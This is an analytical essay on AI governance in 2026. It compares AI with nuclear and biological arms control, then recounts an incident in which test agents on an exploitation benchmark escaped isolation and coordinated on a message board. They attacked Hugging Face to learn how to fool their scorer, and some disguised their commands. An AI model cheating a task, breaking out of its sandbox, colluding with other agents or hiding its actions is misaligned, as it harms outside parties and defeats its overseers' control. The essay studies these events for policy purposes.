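| Accounting for fissile material | Scarce material, with a roughly known amount needed for a bomb | Chips and large data centers are traceable, but no dangerous amount is known and weights can be copied |
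| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Superpowers share an interest in limiting others and have something to offer them | Possible shared interest in safety; access to AI is already on sale |
| Second-strike deterrence | Forces survive an attack, and extra weapons add little | Data centers are exposed, and no plateau is known |
| Negotiated limits such as SALT I | Weapons change slowly enough for talks to keep up | Task length would double about eight times in 30 months |
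| Coded locks and accident agreements | The weapon does not act for itself | Advanced systems might resist correction |

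## Renunciation and warning events as models for AI in 2026

Most nuclear agreements managed weapons that governments meant to keep. In 1969, by contrast, the United States gave up biological weapons entirely and on its own, and most other countries later joined a ban on them. Some people now want governments to renounce the most dangerous kinds of AI.

### What made renunciation cheap in 1969

Germ weapons were easy for Nixon to give up because his advisers saw little military value in them and nuclear weapons were a substitute. It also helped that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended them, and that officials could consider them separately from the chemical weapons that the armed forces wanted to keep.

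Frontier AI as a whole meets none of these conditions. Governments think it is extremely valuable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy treats adopting AI as a race, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

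AI also has far stronger defenders than the Army's biological research, which cost about $20 million a year. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies that have reorganized their work around AI also have no obvious substitute for it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

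AI's dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from its useful ones. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. A company needs the same skill to find and repair flaws in its own software.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with successful efforts to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and rates AI as less favorable on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are Dasdan's judgments, but those on the four conditions above are hard to disagree with.

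### Three narrower bans

A ban on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to the 1969 case. A country whose forces can survive an attack gains little by launching faster, and it already has human commanders. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested that AI companies could also forbid the use of their models for launch authority.

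The line is clear when a machine orders the launch itself, but less clear when AI analyzes the warning, drafts the options and recommends one to a president who has a few minutes to decide. One participant pointed out that slow human communication can help calm a crisis, so a useful rule would also have to protect people's time to think.

Other governments could not detect a violation, because the software would run inside a secret command system and its owner could change it overnight. The ban would therefore depend on governments having little reason to cheat. Most governments probably have little reason, but one that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might have more. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leadership, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

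A ban on superintelligence would cover a much larger danger but be harder to define. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

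The bill covers precursors for a good reason. If it applied only to finished superintelligence, inspectors could not prove a violation until someone had built it. But a ban that includes precursors also covers systems that people already use, which is the objection in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026). Inspectors might find the data center where a company was training a forbidden model, but they would have trouble proving in advance what the model would be able to do.

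The best argument that governments could renounce superintelligence is that nobody could use it safely. A weapon that its owner cannot control has doubtful military value, and Nixon made a similar point about biological weapons. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI do what its developers intend. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Bessent assumes in his remark that the winner of the race stays in control, and governments that believed otherwise would see much less to gain from winning.

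Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would be difficult because developers already use AI for part of this work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI said in September that it had created an "automated research intern". A law would have to draw a line somewhere between a tool that corrects code and a system that designs its successor without people. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention probably dropped their ban on weapons research because of a similar problem with definitions.

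In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a speed limit instead. He suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without the wait, a company producing such a model every four months would produce nine in three years. If the wait simply added to the four months, it would produce five or six.

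An inspector can check a date more easily than a degree of automation. But a company could use a new model on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. Enforcing the wait would take people inside the company with access to its records, somewhat like the inspectors the INF Treaty stationed outside missile factories. Amodei also wants such evaluators. They could check the companies that admitted them, but not a secret government project.

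### Should one country or company stop first?

The usual argument against stopping alone is that others will continue. Dasdan explains why the problem gets worse as more developers join. Suppose each of N developers gains g by racing, and each one's racing causes total harm H, which all of them share equally. Racing then pays for an individual developer if

g > H/N

but all of them would be better off stopping together if H > g. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 40, two developers would each stop, because each would suffer 20 from its own racing. With five, each would suffer only 8 from its own racing, so they all race, and each ends up 30 worse off than if all had stopped.

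The United States could stop in 1969 without knowing what the Soviet Union would do, because its g was close to zero. When the Soviet Union cheated, the United States lost little. A country that stopped developing AI while a rival secretly continued might lose a lot.

The model is less convincing for a disaster that kills everyone, because developers would die too rather than suffer only a share of the harm. But even a developer who took the danger seriously might still conclude that stopping would not reduce the chance of disaster much if a competitor would build the same system a few months later.

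The case for stopping first is that one developer can change what others do. Amodei says companies copy responsible practices when they lose recruits to a competitor that has adopted them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But a developer gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping work.

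OpenAI provided a better test that summer, when it paused some training after a security incident. It described the cost and delay as significant, but it still released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, in early September. A company can evidently stay competitive through a limited pause. If one company stopped for long, it would probably lose customers and researchers to competitors, unless it persuaded those competitors or their governments to stop too. Similarly, a leading country could pause without falling behind if it knew how long its lead was and kept the pause shorter than that.

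### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began with a test of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of them to work on ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

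The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During earlier training, an agent leaves a note for others on an internal software server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents create a new message board |
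| 11 July | Agents run commands on computers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes. They believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

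Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, as saying that the agent had cheated at an assigned task and had "not gone rogue". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Timing partly explains the difference, since Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, before outsiders knew how many agents had taken part. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and many recognized that doing so was outside their task.

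### What followed

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused part of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI. They wanted the tools to slow development if it became necessary, and were not demanding an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

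This movement began before the break-in. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The incident then brought in people who had been less worried. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

In September Amodei called for slower progress, with evaluators inside companies, government involvement in setting the pace, and coordination with China. In November he outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first.

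Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). A company's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, but it does not show that the rules are wrong.

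The government's first response was a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies agreed to on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

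By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models ("The strongest AI bills yet", Transformer, December 2026). None has become law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR estimated, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in that time. Many senior Democrats had privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to offer legislative text, according to the news briefing *AI's economic reckoning*.

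The American and Chinese governments reached only one new agreement. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Huizhong Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). The announcement came about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the 1963 hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither government agreed to any limits, and neither said that the break-in was the reason for the agreement.

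### A fright that the leaders did not share

Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962 and had the power to sign an agreement, whereas the most frightened people in 2026 were researchers and company executives. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026) reports that Trump said during the summit that AI development should stay exactly as it was.

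China also had no direct part in the break-in. Its leaders could regard it as an American company's mistake, and American officials could worry more about China catching up than about the agents. A similar accident at a Chinese company might make the danger seem more like a shared one, though Beijing would have to admit the accident.

The cause was also less clear than in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy could look at photographs of the missiles. Hugging Face did not know for five days who was responsible for the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later blamed both the way it had trained its models and its weak safeguards. People who emphasize the safeguards can conclude that better security would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think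 it would not be enough as agents become more capable.

Kennedy also had incomplete information during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Diplomats' existing proposals for a test ban and faster communications mattered more, because the crisis gave leaders a reason to finish them. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for tools that still have to be developed, so even a frightened president could not have signed a verified limit on AI within a few months.

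### Would anyone be able to refuse?

Several Cold War near misses ended safely because a person hesitated, but nobody was in a position to do that during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

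Some agents declined to take part, including one that described the attack as "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it lacked permission, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents took part.

Refusal protects much less when many agents can do the same job. A submarine captain can prevent a torpedo launch by refusing to fire, but an attack by agents can continue as long as one of them is willing. If each of 50 agents independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

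People supervising AI have an advantage over Petrov in 1983. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, his country might have lost its chance to respond, while stopping an AI test because of a false alarm usually wastes only time and money. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule still depends on somebody noticing the problem.

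More near misses will probably follow. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Frequent, visible failures could give governments several chances to learn before a catastrophe. But people could also get used to them, especially if the damage stays small.

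Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions better, and that this may therefore have been the last clear warning. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The examples were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, but the same methods could also mislead people.

The investigators also depended heavily on OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from their report. They had six days on its premises and far too many messages to read, so they relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.
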